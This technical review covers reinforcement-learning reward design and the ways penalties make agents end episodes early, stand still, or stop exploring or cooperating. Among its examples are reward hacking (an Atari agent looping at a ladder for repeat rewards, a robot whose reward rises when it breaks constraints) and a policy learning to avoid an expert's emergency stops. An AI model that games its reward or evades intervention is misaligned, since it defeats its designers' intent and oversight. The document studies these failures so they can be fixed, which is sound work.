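In a well-documented case from Atari games, an agent put off the end of an episode. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played with rewards that a network had learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward function also rewarded the agent each time it reached the top of the ladder, with no limit on repeats. The trained agent stayed there indefinitely, because it could keep collecting rewards at the ladder, whereas finishing the level would have left it with an implicit reward of zero from then on.

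*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (October 2026) describes a subtler version of the problem. It trains a robot with a method that converts each violation of a safety constraint into a termination probability δ and multiplies the reward by 1 − δ. This works as intended while rewards are positive. But suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, a total of −2. If the robot also breaks a constraint badly enough to make δ = 0.9, the total rises to −0.2, and at δ = 1 it is 0. The paper raises the concern that a robot in serious violation has no incentive to limit its power use. The arithmetic implies a worse problem, because breaking a constraint raises the reward for that step whenever the penalties outweigh the task reward.

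Agents can also learn to end episodes without trying when an attempt earns nothing, even if it isn't penalized. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains agents to write and submit programs. Early in training, most submissions score close to zero, which is also what an agent would get for submitting nothing. Without a correction, the share of episodes that ended with no submission rose over the first twenty training steps. The study therefore applies a penalty of 1.5 for never submitting, which ranks that outcome below any genuine attempt but above a dishonest one. It also caps the total penalty for repeated minor faults, such as resubmitting an identical program. Such a cap limits how much penalty an agent can avoid by stopping early.

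### Giving each ending its own value

The most direct remedy is to replace the implicit zero with a number. Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state that continues forever, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. The value of the last step then becomes

r + γ × (reward for the end state)/(1 − γ)

If the discriminator gives the end state the same −0.69 as every other state, then with γ = 0.99 the end state is worth about −69, the discounted sum of an endless series of such penalties, so the agent no longer gains by ending the episode early. Potential-based shaping removes that gain too, through its large final penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues tested learning a value for the end state on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, using human demonstrations. With an always-positive reward, the agent failed completely without this value despite 600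 demonstrations, but quickly learned to imitate them once the value was learned.

This remedy uses one value for every kind of ending. The neutral-reward study tested its own version of the remedy in the gridworlds, where success rates were 26% with four doors, 70% with two doors and 76% with lava, all lower than with the plain always-negative reward. If the demonstrations always end well, the discriminator learns that being in the end state is good, but an agent can also reach that state through the wrong door. Separate values for good and bad endings avoid this problem, but the designer has to know which endings are bad.

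### Keeping step rewards at or above zero

If no step can have a negative reward, the agent can never gain by ending the episode early. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) keeps rewards from going negative by multiplying by an energy factor, where other designs subtract an energy penalty. The robot's reward is 1 while it stays within set bounds and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as it uses more energy. Wasting energy therefore reduces the reward but never makes it negative. The lunar study likewise rewards low power use instead of penalising high use.

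Other training code for legged robots keeps the penalties but doesn't let the total for a step fall below zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to software for training walking robots, includes code that adds up the rewards and penalties for each step and replaces any negative sum with zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* switches this on by default. A step that earns 0.5 for following a command and loses 0.8 for jerky movement therefore counts as 0, not −0.3, so the robot can't increase its total reward by falling over to avoid the penalty.

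Clipping turns total rewards of −0.3 and −3 both into 0, so when an agent early in training gets a negative total at every step, the clipped rewards don't distinguish bad steps from worse ones. Falling is then no worse than standing, because both earn zero. A designer can make falling worse by adding a penalty for it after clipping. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py* supports such a penalty, but its default weight is zero.

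The guide suggests weights between −1 and −10 for the penalty for falling, but the code multiplies them by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, so even a weight of −10 subtracts only 0.2. With a tracking weight of 1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that follows its speed command perfectly collects a discounted total of up to 2. Once it walks well, most of what it loses by falling is the reward it would have earned afterwards.

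Non-negative rewards can also make failure too attractive. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps, with +1 for each correct step, +10 for completing the task and nothing for failure. An agent that takes 20 correct steps and then fails collects 20, while one that succeeds in five steps collects 15. The researchers found that comparisons between attempts depended largely on accumulated step rewards rather than on task completion. They switched to a scheme that penalizes wrong actions and unsuccessful endings.

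The survey *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) recommends reward scaling and curiosity bonuses to prevent early termination caused by harsh penalties. Scaling can change the best policy only if it shrinks the penalties relative to the other rewards. A curiosity bonus offsets the penalty for each step, but usually only until the agent's surroundings become familiar.

### Separating time limits from real endings

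Many episodes end only because the designer wants to restart the simulation. If the software records such a time-out as a terminal state, the agent learns that the future after it is worth zero. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, so that wandering forever is worth −100. The last step before a time-out should have a target of −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. Recording the time-out as terminal changes the target to −1, which makes wandering look much better than it is. With a reward of +1 per step, the same error makes carrying on look less valuable than it is.

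*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) argues that the agent should receive the remaining time as an input if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only for training, the learning rule should add the estimated value of the last state, as though the episode had continued.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot that restarts when it falls or after 20 seconds. The network that predicts future rewards can predict a fall but not a time-out, because it doesn't receive the time as an input. Adding the estimated future value at time-outs raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough terrain. Widely used software at the time did not distinguish time-outs from other restarts.

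The same mistake can turn an ending into a severe, unintended penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can press an emergency stop while an existing policy receives further training. When the researchers recorded each stop as terminal and set the reward for interventions to zero, the policy still learned to avoid being stopped, but it drifted away from the original policy and its success rate collapsed. Their solution is to end the episode but keep the next state's value in the update, so that a stop doesn't erase the expected future reward.

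### Whether this is despair

At c = 5, an agent with accurate estimates is right to choose the pit under the reward as written. A route planner that added up the penalties for the two options would make the same choice. Describing the agent as despairing would wrongly suggest that it has given up on a goal it should still be pursuing, when the designer made the mistake in specifying the reward.

An agent can also end up in a pit when the goal is the better destination. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has a grid with a pit four steps from the start and a goal eight steps away. With γ = 0.95, the pit is the better destination only if its reward exceeds 7.774. At a pit reward of +5 the agent should go to the goal, but in all ten runs it ended in the pit. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn the goal's value. This is closer to giving up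 too soon, but the pit's reward was positive, so punishment cannot explain the agent's choice. Its final behaviour alone would not distinguish this agent from the one at c = 5.

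## Doing nothing when action is penalised

An agent that is penalised only for acting can avoid the penalty by staying where it is, whereas an agent that is penalised on every step must reach an exit to stop the penalties.

### How a movement cost makes waiting pay

Suppose a goal worth +10 lies nine moves away, each move carries a penalty of m, and waiting carries none. Without discounting, going to the goal returns 10 − 9m and waiting returns 0, so waiting is optimal once m exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. With γ = 0.9 the threshold drops to about 0.70, because the reward comes on the last move and is discounted more than the earlier penalties. If waiting were also penalised by m, an agent in a 100-step episode would lose 100m by waiting throughout, and going to the goal would be better at any m.

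The same choice arises for a robot arm that loses points for hard contact but none for touching nothing, and for a language model that loses points for wrong answers but none for abstaining.

An agent can still learn to wait when m is below the threshold. At m = 0.5 the direct route returns 5.5, but an untrained agent doesn't know that route. If it takes 40 moves to find the goal, its return is −10, and if it wanders for 100 moves without finding the goal, its return is −50. Any attempt longer than 20 moves has a negative return. The agent may therefore learn to stop moving before it can reach the goal quickly enough for a positive return.

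The agent at m = 0.5 stays as still as the one at m = 2, though waiting is optimal only at m = 2. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by scoring the motionless agent and a competent one on the same full reward. If the competent agent scores higher, the motionless one is stuck in a suboptimal policy. A weaker test is to add the penalty to an agent that can already do the task. If it then stops, the reason cannot be a failure to discover the task.

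### Robots that stand still

Engineers who train walking robots penalise torque, fast joint movement and hard impacts, partly to spare the motors. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot moved unnaturally when penalties on joint torque and velocity were low and stood still when they were high. They explain that standing is already "a good local minimum", meaning that small changes to the policy lower its score even if a large change would raise it. A standing robot that begins to twitch its legs is penalised for the movement at once, but it doesn't follow the commanded speed any better until it can coordinate a step.

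Their solution was a penalty curriculum, which starts training with weak penalties and raises them gradually. They multiplied every cost by a factor k, except the cost for missing the objective itself, such as the commanded speed. After each training iteration, k changes according to

k(j + 1) = k(j)^d

with k(0) = 0.3 and d = 0.997. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so k climbs towards 1 without passing it. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the starting value by watching whether the robot stands still during the first hundred iterations.

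In the example with the goal nine moves away, multiplying the penalty per move by 0.3 reduces it from 0.5 to 0.15. The clumsy 40-move trip then returns +4 instead of −10, so the agent has a reason to keep moving while it improves.

ANYmal kept walking as the penalties approached full strength, and a controller trained this way ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% above the robot's previous record. This suggests that walking was better than standing still all along, but it doesn't prove it, because a walking policy can also be stuck in a local minimum.

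Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the more direct comparison. They found that their robot could learn to stand still because this satisfied several penalty terms at once, so they trained it on

reward = (reward for following the commanded velocity) − k × (sum of penalties)

and raised k steadily from 0 to 1. They also trained robots without a curriculum, and averaged three runs for each setup. The robots without it learned more slowly, varied more between runs and ended with a lower average reward. They kept their penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly. Since k had reached 1 by the end, both groups were working for the same reward, and the lower score shows that the robots without the curriculum were stuck. A third group, trained on velocity alone, followed commands very well but scored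 very low once Aractingi and colleagues counted the penalties.

The velocity term also rewards a robot for standing still. It is proportional to exp(−error²), so a motionless robot receives 78% of the maximum when the commanded speed is 0.5 m/s, compared with 11% at 1.5 m/s. Training began with low commanded speeds, so walking could add the least reward early in training, when the robot was worst at it.

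Standing still can also be a trap without any subtracted penalty. Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, trained a robot that has to squat and push off hard before it can reach any of the rewards for being in the air. To stop penalties from dominating, they multiplied them in:

reward = r⁺ × exp(−‖r⁻‖²/σ)

Here r⁺ is the sum of the positive terms, r⁻ represents the penalties, and σ sets the scale. The result shrinks as the penalties grow but never falls below zero. Even so, robots that trained on long jumps from the start soon settled into standing, although they received the extra training time that the others had spent on jumping in place. Their mean reward was still high, because a standing robot can safely collect small rewards for its posture.

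In the first stage of training for the robots that learned to jump, some episodes began with the robot already in the air and moving upwards, so it received rewards for height before it had learned to jump. After training, the robot jumped 90 cm. Standing was therefore a local optimum here, caused more by a shortage of early success than by the size of the penalties.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a humanoid robot 90 cm tall. A policy trained from scratch tends to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling, and with the usual reward for matching the commanded speed, "this timidity is never overcome". The reward weights help to explain why. At each step, the robot receives up to 2 points for matching the commanded speed, 2 for matching the commanded turning rate and 1.1 for staying upright. A robot that halts on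 a straight course still receives at least 3.1 of the 5.1 points, whereas a fall can end the episode and, with it, all further reward.

Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 per step whenever the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command. The robot can slow down on a difficult beam and keep the bonus, but it loses the bonus if it stops. The finished policy crossed stepping stones and beams in 99.9% of simulated trials. A robot that reliable would probably have received more reward than a stationary one even without the bonus, which suggests that stopping is a local optimum. Their ablations do not isolate the bonus, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown.

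### Penalty curricula since then

Hwangbo and colleagues' curriculum advances with the number of training iterations, whether or not the robot has learned anything. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects, starts the penalties at zero and increases them with the curriculum level. That level rises when the robot completes at least ten stages of its task in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than five. *Shape Your Body* (2026) combines a curriculum with the same clipping of negative reward totals used in LeggedGym-Ex.

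*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) makes the broadest comparison. It trains an agent on the task reward alone, then switches to the full reward, which includes penalties on how the agent behaves. This beat training on the full reward from the start in almost all cases, and by the most where the behavioural terms had heavy weights or substantially hindered learning the task. The order of training cannot change which policy is best under the final reward, so this pattern fits an agent that stops too early.

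A robot's failure to move is not always evidence about penalties. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that a humanoid trained without the full method never got up. All of its episodes ended because it had failed to rise for two seconds, compared with 6.7% for the full method. But the researchers had removed the curriculum, the balance rewards and some of the information used in training all at once, so any of the three could have been responsible.

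### When the final penalty is too heavy

A gradual start cannot help if the full penalty makes inaction optimal. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) comes close to the test with an agent that already knows the task. The researchers took one controller that had learned without an energy penalty and trained it further with five different penalty weights. They then measured how often it cleared a 6 cm step:

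| Energy weight | Steps cleared |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% |
| 4 | 39.8% |
| 6 | about the same as at 4 |
| 8 | 11.8% |

At a weight of 8, the robot did not clear a single step in most episodes. All five controllers started with the same skill, so a failure to discover how to climb cannot explain the collapse. The reward probably favoured staying down over climbing, although the study does not compare the returns of the two.

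A robot that climbs less uses less energy, so the researchers compared energy use only between episodes with the same number of steps climbed. In one-step episodes, energy use fell from 740 J without the penalty to 505 J at a penalty weight of 8. The penalty therefore made climbing more efficient, though it also made climbing rare.

Aractingi and colleagues found a gentler trade-off on Solo12. Raising the weight on power loss from 0 to 4 cut consumption from 17.7 to 10.2 watts and raised the velocity error from 0.079 to 0.145 m/s. They say that training fails above a weight of 10, but the error they list at a weight of 20 is only 0.275 m/s for a command of 1.5 m/s, so the robot cannot have been standing still. *LoComposition* (2026) also found that heavier energy penalties made a four-legged robot more efficient but less likely to spend energy on difficult terrain. It used the heaviest weight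 tested at which the robot could still cross such terrain.

A penalty can also make an agent keep to a habit rather than stay still. The robot in *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) starts with a gait learned on flat ground and is penalised for every adjustment to it, so it can minimise the penalty by walking as before. Policies trained with six penalty weights from −100 to 0 all succeeded on nearly flat ground, but those with weights heavier than −10 did worse on high steps and steep slopes, where the robot needed to adjust its gait.

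### Waiting until the last moment

Discounting normally encourages an agent to act at once, but it encourages delay when the reward arrives at a fixed time and the agent can only change when it incurs the penalties. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target up to 5 m away, and rewarded it for its position only during the last second. The penalties for torque, acceleration and collisions applied throughout and were larger when the robot walked, so it learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

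Suppose the robot makes 50 decisions per second and γ = 0.99. Postponing a run by three seconds multiplies its discounted penalty by 0.99^150, or about 0.22, and doesn't affect the final reward as long as the robot arrives in time. Waiting therefore maximises the discounted sum. Rudin and colleagues make this argument in general terms and do not present the behaviour as a failure to learn. The discounting does not match what the designer cares about, since a joule spent after five seconds drains the battery as much as one spent at the start.

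They added a small penalty for moving slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from the target, which makes prolonged waiting less rewarding. To help a robot that has not yet discovered the target, they also rewarded movement towards it early in training, and removed this reward once the robot earned half of the maximum task reward.

Being free to pause also helped. A robot trained to keep to a commanded speed loses reward whenever it slows down before a jump. It could reliably cross gaps of only 0.15 m, while a robot judged only on its final position crossed gaps of 1.2 m.

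### Penalties for side effects

Some penalties target the agent's effect on its surroundings. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The idea is that an action such as breaking a vase interferes with many possible goals, so the designer does not have to list every kind of damage. The agent learns Q-values for a set of randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and its own reward becomes

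R − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Each Qᵢ is the estimate for one auxiliary reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, and its estimate is 10 if the agent waits and 7 if it pushes a crate into a corner. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for pushing the crate is 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.2, while the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

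Turner and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent cannot collect any auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so every Qᵢ falls to zero and the fraction equals 1. The net reward for reaching the goal is therefore 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67. It follows from the formula that when λ is above 1, the net reward is negative, so inaction is optimal and the agent never enters the goal.

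They suggest that a designer can use this threshold by starting with a heavy penalty and lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. The order matters because an agent that does too little is easier to correct than one that has already broken something.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which an agent creates or removes patterns of cells and can destroy fragile ones. They used one auxiliary reward and raised λ steadily during training to a final value of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without the penalty and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. These weights cannot be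 compared directly with those from 2019, because the later formula does not divide by the value of doing nothing.

The agents that stopped had trained under a curriculum that began with very weak penalties. This makes it less likely that they stopped because of penalties for clumsy early attempts, but Turner and colleagues do not show that inaction was optimal. Errors in the learned Q-values may have contributed, because they can cause a harmless move to be penalised as a side effect, whereas waiting never incurs a penalty however bad the estimates are.

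Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a much sharper transition in a sweep of penalty weights on SafeLife, in a task where agents remove patterns. Varying the weight made little difference while it was small. Performance dropped quickly once the weight passed about 0.35, but side effects fell to near zero only at higher weights. In between, agents were worse at the task and no safer, so no intermediate weight gave a good compromise. The sweep does not show whether a policy that removed patterns without damage was available.

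In a harder task where agents create patterns, every trained agent did worse than a dummy that took no actions. The evaluation score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores zero. An agent that earns full reward in a very short episode scores close to 100, but side effects of 0.5 cancel that score. Doing nothing scored best, but only among the policies that training had found.

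### When a lone attempt to cooperate is punished

A team can learn to do nothing even when every member would gain from acting. Researchers study this with a predator-and-prey game described in *ReMIX* (2023). Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. If two agents next to the same prey try to catch it at the same time, the team gets +10 and both agents leave the grid with the prey. If an agent tries alone, the team gets a penalty p. Eight agents can make four captures, for a total of 40, while a team that never tries gets 0.

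Suppose two agents stand next to a prey. Catching it together earns a reward of 10, and a lone attempt earns a negative reward p. The second agent picks at random from six actions: four moves, staying still and catching. If the first agent tries to catch, the second joins it one time in six, so the average reward is 10/6 + 5p/6. If the first does something else, the second makes a lone attempt one time in six, so the average is p/6. Catching therefore has the higher average only when p is above −2.5. At p = −2, catching averages 0 and not catching averages −0.33, but at p = −4 the averages are −1.67 and −0.67.

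The penalty at which catching starts to look worse changes during training. If the partner has come to prefer another action and picks at random only 10% of the time, it tries to catch on one step in 60, and catching looks worse for any penalty beyond about −0.17. Each agent that gives up makes catching less rewarding on average for the others, although a capture is still worth +10. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent rejects an action that is excellent with the right partner because it judges the action by its average reward over what its partners do.

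Standard methods such as VDN and QMIX can learn to do nothing because they cannot fully represent the value of an action that is good if the partner does the same and bad otherwise. VDN adds up one value estimate per agent. QMIX combines the estimates more flexibly, but the team's value can never fall when one agent's estimate rises. QTRAN estimates the value of the whole team's joint action, and weighted QMIX puts more emphasis on the better joint actions.

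*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), which learns payoffs for pairs of agents, compared several of these methods. *UneVEn* (2020) made the game harder by requiring three agents for each capture. *CURO* (2022) tested a curriculum method on both versions.

| Study | Agents per capture | Penalty | Failed | Learned to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Coordination Graphs* | 2 | −2 | VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning | Deep Coordination Graphs; QTRAN more slowly |
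| *CURO* | 2 | −2 | QMIX | Weighted QMIX, CURO |
| *CURO* | 3 | −2 | Weighted QMIX and the other value-based methods | CURO |
| *UneVEn* | 3 | 0 | | VDN, QMIX |
| *UneVEn* | 3 | Higher penalties | VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, weighted QMIX | |

*UneVEn* rewards a capture with only +1, so its penalties are not on the same scale as the others. Its results still show that the penalty caused VDN and QMIX to fail, since both solved the game without a penalty and failed at all three higher penalties.

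Agents that did nothing in these games could have earned more, because other methods did so under the same rules and rewards. The size of the penalty alone does not predict the outcome. Weighted QMIX coped with a penalty of −2 when a capture needed two agents but failed in *CURO*'s larger game, where a capture needed three. When three agents are in position and two of them act at random, those two both join in only one time in 36, and the turning point moves from −2.5 to about −0.42.

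Fewer methods tend to succeed as the penalty grows. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested three penalties. VDN and QMIX failed at all three, while weighted QMIX solved the game at −2. The paper describes the failed agents as avoiding prey "for fear of the punishment", but the averages above are enough to produce that behaviour. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents crowding into a corner of the grid, and only its own method converged quickly and reliably as the penalty grew. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that only its own method learned the best strategy at all three penalties it tested.

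The ranking of methods can also change with the penalty. In *AgentMixer* (2024), a full view of the game helped a method called MAT do best when lone attempts were not penalised, but AgentMixer did best at a penalty of −1 with only a partial view.

Once agents learn to do nothing, the habit is hard to unlearn because they stop seeing evidence that acting can be better. *Deep Coordination Graphs* reports that when the learned policy no longer tries to catch prey, the agents stop experiencing the reward for a coordinated capture. Even methods that could represent the value of such a capture correctly then have almost no examples to learn it from.

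## Avoiding exploration after early penalties

Like the hunting agents, an agent working alone can abandon a good option, because once it stops trying an action, it stops collecting the evidence that would correct an estimate that is too low. A few bad outcomes early in training can therefore lead an agent to avoid its best option, even if it isn't risk-averse and the designer wrote the right reward.

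### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a stove lid and then avoided cold lids too (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*). Writing about people and organisations, Denrell and March showed that learners who simply repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even without the cautious temperament that researchers usually use to explain such behaviour.

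Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +3 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = +0.7, so the best policy is always to take it. A greedy learner that starts without the odds tries the gamble once, then picks whichever option has the higher average reward so far. If it wins seven times before its first loss, its total is 21 − 20 = +1 and it keeps gambling. If it wins only six times before that loss, its total is 18 − 20 = −2, so the gamble's average falls below 0 and the learner switches to the safe option. It never switches back, because the gamble's average can change only when the learner gambles.

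The learner therefore abandons the gamble permanently if its first loss comes within seven tries, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Learners that keep gambling after the first loss can still quit after a later one.

The table compares this gamble with one that has a smaller loss and the same average.

| | Large loss | Small loss |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | +3 or −20 | +1.33 or −5 |
| Average payoff | +0.7 | +0.7 |
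| The first loss ends it if it comes within | 7 tries | 4 tries |
| Chance of that | 52% | 34% |
| Chance of quitting sooner or later | about 75% | about 43% |

Both gambles are equally worth taking, so a heavier penalty itself makes this learner more likely to give up. This is because a larger loss takes more wins to offset, and the learner may not have had time to collect them.

Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias arises because a learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while one that underrates an option avoids it and doesn't. The bias remains even if the learner chooses the option less often instead of dropping it. In the example, a learner that loses on its first try needs seven wins in a row to bring its total back above zero. If it tries the gamble on one round in twenty, those seven tries take about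 140 rounds, and another loss would set it back further.

*Adaptive learning and risk taking* (Denrell, 2007) showed that a learner can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average and symmetric outcomes, even if it is risk-neutral and learns optimally. But if the gamble has rare, large losses, learners can become too fond of it, because a short run of tries often contains no loss. Changing the −20 to −30 lowers the gamble's average to −0.3, which makes the safe option better, but 53% of learners would still see only wins in their first six tries. Rare, heavy penalties therefore tend to make some learners quit after a loss and leave the others, which have been lucky so far, overconfident.

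The way an agent learns also matters. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The model has two settings: the learning rate α, and a number β that measures how strongly the learner favours the option with the higher estimate. In the long run the learner comes to prefer the worse, safe option if

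α(β + 1) > 2

With α = 0.5 this happens once β exceeds 3, and with α = 0.1 only once β exceeds 19. An agent that reacts strongly to each outcome and always acts on its current estimates is therefore the most prone to this. The risky option's reward is below zero only about 7% of the time, but below the safe option's reward 31% of the time. A reward lower than the alternative's can be enough to make the agent avoid the risky option, so the effect doesn't require negative rewards.

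Slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but Denrell and March note that it also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad. Outside information can help too. Denrell found that learners take more risks if they can see what the option they rejected would have yielded. In simulations by Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, some learners returned to the risky option when they moderately copied others' choices, and the behaviour of 585 people in online experiments fitted the model.

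### When the penalty comes before the reward

The learner in the example receives +3 on most of its early tries, but in many tasks an untrained agent runs into penalties almost at once and can only get the reward by doing many things right. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and loses points for damaging itself. At first, the robot is much more likely to damage itself than to rescue anyone, so a penalty that seems sensible may teach it not to search.

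Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this result with a robot hand. The hand had to press a block with a force of more than 5 newtons (N), which earned +1 and ended the episode. To make it gentle, they added a penalty for impact, which they defined as the increase in force from one time step to the next. An increase of m newtons changed the reward by

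−m × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2)))]

The formula gives a penalty close to zero for a light touch and close to m for a blow. The penalty is 0.02 for a force increase of 0.5 N, 1 for 2 N, and 4.99 for 5 N. A fingertip that strikes the block with just over 5 N in a single step therefore ends up with a total reward of about −4. If it instead builds up the force over eleven steps of 0.5 N, which takes just over half a second at 20 steps per second, the penalties add up to 0.26 and the total reward is +0.74, ignoring discounting.

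A gentle press is therefore better than never touching the block, which returns 0. Even so, agents with this reward reliably learned to avoid all contact. Without the impact penalty, they learned to press the block quickly, so the task was not too hard. They avoided contact because an untrained hand hits things hard, and its early contacts brought penalties before it had discovered the +1.

Even a small penalty can deter exploration. In a harder version of the task, the block broke if an impact exceeded 3 N, which ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success earned +5. With these rewards, an attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than one time in eleven. Agents trained on this reward alone broke the block a few times and then learned to stay away from it. Adding the impact penalty made learning easier here, even though it increased the total punishment, probably because it differs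 between a light touch and a hard one, whereas the agent receives the −0.5 only when the block breaks.

The Atari game Pitfall! was for years the best-known case. Its 255 rooms contain only 32 positive rewards, and many ordinary mistakes lose the player a few points. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a review of research on Atari games, notes that random play in Pitfall! and Tennis is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so many simple agents learn to stay put. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, standard algorithms still scored zero or less in Pitfall! after as many as 22 billion frames of play. The agents stood still or paced back and forth near the start. The maximum score is about 112,000, so standing still was far from the best policy.

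### Somewhere to stay for free

An agent that encounters penalties before rewards can avoid exploring only if it has a way to avoid the penalties. In Pitfall!, it can stand still without being penalized. The clearest study of how such a safe option affects learning is the invisible-path experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues, in which a penalty of 1/128 per false step cut the success rate of all six networks to zero.

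The task, MysteryPath, has a new path in every episode, so even an agent that remembers its mistakes and avoids repeating them will make some. False steps are avoidable in principle, so the penalty doesn't change the highest possible return, which is why Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the optimum as unchanged. However, an agent that doesn't know the path also learns something about it from each penalized step.

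Each network had ten training runs of 20 million steps. With the penalty and no exploration bonus, no agent ever reached the goal. The typical number of false steps per episode fell to zero, and episodes ran to their 128-step limit. The error of the network that predicts future rewards also fell almost to zero, because it only had to predict that nothing would happen. The agents failed because they never received the +1 for reaching the goal, so they had no success to learn from.

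These agents' policies kept a high entropy, which is a standard measure of how random an agent's choices are. The agents moved unpredictably, but only among squares they could enter without a penalty. Engineers often track entropy to check that an agent is still exploring, but here high entropy would have misled them. Counting newly visited squares or false steps would have revealed the problem.

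Another version of the task had no penalty and instead gave the agent a tiny reward, a tenth of 1/128, whenever it re-entered a familiar square. Collecting this reward forever would yield at most about 0.16 after discounting, far less than the +1 for reaching the goal. Success rates still fell from 14–20% to 2–7% in the five networks with memory, nearly the same effect as a small penalty for entering unfamiliar squares.

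Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried a comparable penalty in MemoryS13, a task in which the agent looks at an object near the start, walks down a corridor and picks the matching object out of two. The penalty was 1/845 per move, where 845 is the step limit. Performance did not collapse. The two networks that did best without the penalty dropped only from 76% to 68% and from 86% to 79%. Three others stayed at about 50%, the score for guessing, whereas agents that had stopped moving would have scored zero. The network without memory improved from 35% to 50%.

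The paper attributes this to MemoryS13 having no equivalent penalty-free state in which an agent can settle. That explanation is incomplete, because the paper's appendix describes a "done" action that lets the agent wait without penalty. A more likely explanation is that the reward is easy to find. An agent that walks to the end of the corridor and guesses is right half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while the penalties for a 20-move trip total only 0.02. The agent is likely to find the reward before it learns to avoid penalties by staying still. A penalty-free state therefore seems to trap agents mainly when they haven't yet found anything better.

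### When a penalty lowers the value of harmless states

In the gamble example, a loss affects the estimate for only one option, but in a neural network it can also lower the estimates for similar states. If the network represents two squares so similarly that 80% of any correction to one carries over to the other, lowering the estimate for a square at the water's edge by 10 also lowers the estimate for a harmless square inland by 8.

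Mani and colleagues observed something similar in the agent that paced near the start in Island Navigation. They made four versions of the island, with different starting points, goals and water, so that the agent couldn't memorise a route. The pacing agent's Q-values were about as low well away from the water as next to it. The agent that also received its distance from the water assigned low values to squares one step from the water and high values to squares three steps away, and it explored much more of the island.

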